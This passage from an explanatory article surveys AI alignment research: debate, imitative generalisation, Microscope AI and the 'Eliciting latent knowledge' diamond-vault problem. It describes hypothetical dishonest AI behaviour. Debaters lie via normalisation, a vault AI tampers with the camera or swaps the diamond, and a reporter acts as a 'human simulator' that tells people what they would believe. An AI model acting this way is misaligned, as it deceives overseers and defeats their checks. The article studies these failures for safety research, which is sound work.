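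Irving replied that the last step is harder than it looks, because the judge must estimate the probability of one sentence given all the others, and any of the other 999,999 might affect it. Shah thought the debaters could quote from the rest of the library as a reference work, and said that if they couldn't, ordinary debates would face the same difficulty. Irving had tried to design such a debate and could not find a form that people could judge. He took this as evidence that there may be none, or at least that finding one would take work.

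A dishonest debater could also exploit the limited size of each debate, a strategy that Irving calls lying via normalisation. For example, suppose a dial has 100 marks and a pointer that rests on exactly one of them. When asked about any group of ten marks, the debater claims there is a 30 per cent chance that the pointer is in that group. Each claim may seem reasonable in its own debate, but the probabilities for the ten groups add up to 300 per cent. Learning a proper prior would require checking the total, perhaps by sampling claims from all round the dial and penalising the model when they are too high. Irving suspected that the best version of the scheme might be debate with some extra questioning, but he thought this check on the total was new.

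He gives an example from economics, based on a post by Tyler Cowen. Suppose that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply responds weakly. A model might recommend both policies in separate conversations without contradicting itself in either. Hubinger proposed letting a debater point out what its opponent would have said to a different question. This would expose the contradiction about supply, but he acknowledges that some inconsistencies could be spread over too many statements to show to a person.

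Shah worried that debaters who were intelligent enough would eventually find any case in which judgements about a few statements give the wrong total. Irving answered that an approximation can be safe even against a very clever opponent. Computers round numbers, but for some calculations mathematicians can prove that the rounding error stays within a known limit for every input. Nobody has proved such a limit for human judgements about a library, so the comparison shows only that Shah's worry does not necessarily rule out the method.

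### When z is a neural network

The third form of z is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. In Barnes's example, neuron 327 is labeled as detecting dog ears and the final neuron as indicating a husky. A person could run the network on a new photograph and use the notes to interpret its activity. The search would start from a network already trained on D and adjust the weights and the notes together.

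The notes could be wrong without affecting the fit. If every husky in D stands on snow, labelling a snow detector as a husky detector fits the training data just as well. The person therefore has to judge whether the notes agree with the network's structure. If they see that snow can activate the "husky" neuron without any contribution from ears, tail or coat, they can reject the note as implausible.

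With this form, people can leave some parts unexplained. The blind person in Barnes's comparison would not need to know how the network finds edges if there were reliable detectors for ears and tails. Parts that have no familiar name are harder. Barnes says it is unclear what kind of notes would let a person use everything a network has learned, or judge whether its calculations are plausible.

Christiano moved towards this form. He had imagined z as something much bigger than a neural network, with another network summarising it, but about a year after proposing the scheme he wrote that he had come to think z would have to reflect the structure of the unaligned network, the one developers would get by simply training on D. Irving also thought z would probably end up as a set of weights.

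If so, the scheme comes close to Microscope AI, an idea from the researcher Chris Olah. Developers train a network, study what it has learned, and use this knowledge to help people do the task, without using the network itself. They do not have to deploy an agent, and they can look for dangerous or unreliable parts before relying on what they find. An early example of such a tool is the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of pictures showing what neurons in several image networks respond to. Barnes reports that the team behind it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

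In microscope AI, people look for a readable account after training the network, while in imitative generalisation they search among readable accounts from the start. Searching from the start lets a human prior influence what the network learns, as the search over prompts does. Both ideas depend on a readable account existing. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a network on the positions of the planets over a few hundred days, and it predicts their future positions accurately. The network might contain something like the law of gravity, or only a large set of numerical rules of thumb that happen to work, and its owners could not tell which from accurate predictions alone.

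### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) test imitative generalisation against an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery by predicting what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carrying out the sequence whose predicted video people judge best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The videos may look the same, but the system could hardly predict them correctly without representing the tampering somewhere.

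The researchers want to add a reporter, a part that uses the system's internal representations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these. A direct translator follows the accurate rule, converting the system's own representation of events into human terms. A human simulator follows the convincing rule, working out what a person who saw the video would believe. The two disagree when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there.

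Christiano and colleagues go through several ways of improving the training data, looking for a counterexample to each:

- **A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result.** This defeats a reporter that copies an ordinary observer. If there are a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of, an observer might check three and miss the one that the operator used. But a reporter could reason more thoroughly than the observer with the same human concepts, check all hundred, and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.
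- **AI assistants help people to understand more.** Amplification or debate might teach people the missing physics. But training a network may be a cheaper way to gain some kinds of knowledge than anything resembling science. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold might cost much less to train than one that can also explain why.
- **Imitative generalisation finds the best change to people's picture of the world.** This might close the gap, because the search can adopt whatever predicts best instead of waiting for scientists to discover it. The counterexample is that the best picture may no longer contain the things people ask about.

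The researchers call this last problem an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world. A person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the system might record what is at each point in space. Translating between these is easy, because a program can search the points for the diamond and check which description matches its position. But the model that predicts the video best may have no part that corresponds to a diamond. People who adopted it as z could predict every frame from the camera and still not know whether someone had stolen the diamond.

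A human prior would presumably favour a z that kept familiar objects. But as with the guides to huskies, even a small advantage in fit can outweigh the prior when D is large enough.

Christiano and colleagues do not think this makes the problem hopeless. People who could inspect the whole model as it ran might eventually see how its parts correspond to ordinary objects, and the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. But they would need a way to recognise the right correspondence in any model, and training a reporter on easy examples could again produce a human simulator. The researchers conclude that better data are not enough and that training must somehow favour the direct translator, but they found counterexamples to the methods they considered for doing that.

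The researchers deliberately set a severe standard, rejecting a method if they can describe any possible case in which it fails, however unlikely. They find that imitative generalisation cannot guarantee accurate answers, even assuming that all its technical problems have been solved. It may still work on the networks that people build in practice, whose concepts could be closer to human ones. The researchers hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but the forum index *Eliciting latent knowledge* includes posts from May 2025 by David Matolcsi on obstacles in their group's research agenda.

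### The cost of leaving knowledge out

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the same network without safeguards. But a safe system might also perform worse. In *Inaccessible information*, Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by running quick tests on things it can easily measure. Its software would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and it would struggle to hire, because its tests would not detect these problems. He fears that people who relied only on knowledge they could check would lose in the same way to AI systems that used everything they knew. One reader who reviewed the post was more pessimistic, and expected that any way of accessing the knowledge people cannot check would either reduce performance or create new risks.

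How much knowledge cannot be put into a form people can read is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is indirect. The shortfall of Biddulph and Carroll's prompts is one ambiguous sign that such knowledge exists. There could be much more of it in protein folding.

In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving describes two ways people might still be safe. The readable account might be close enough to what the network has learned that safety margins cover the difference. Or developers might find a working method of eliciting latent knowledge, and then restrict the model to acting on what people can interpret. He also hopes that a system could decline to answer questions that no debate can settle, provided that enough useful questions remain.

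People sometimes need only the right answer, not the knowledge behind it. The owner of the vault doesn't have to understand how an attack on the camera exploits the physics of transistors, as long as the system reports that the picture is false. A readable z would have to include that physics, while a direct translator would only have to give the right answer. If developers could train such a translator, much of a network's knowledge could remain unreadable without making the system much less safe. The owner would then have to trust that the reporter was a translator and not a human simulator, even though both give the same answer in every case the owner can check.
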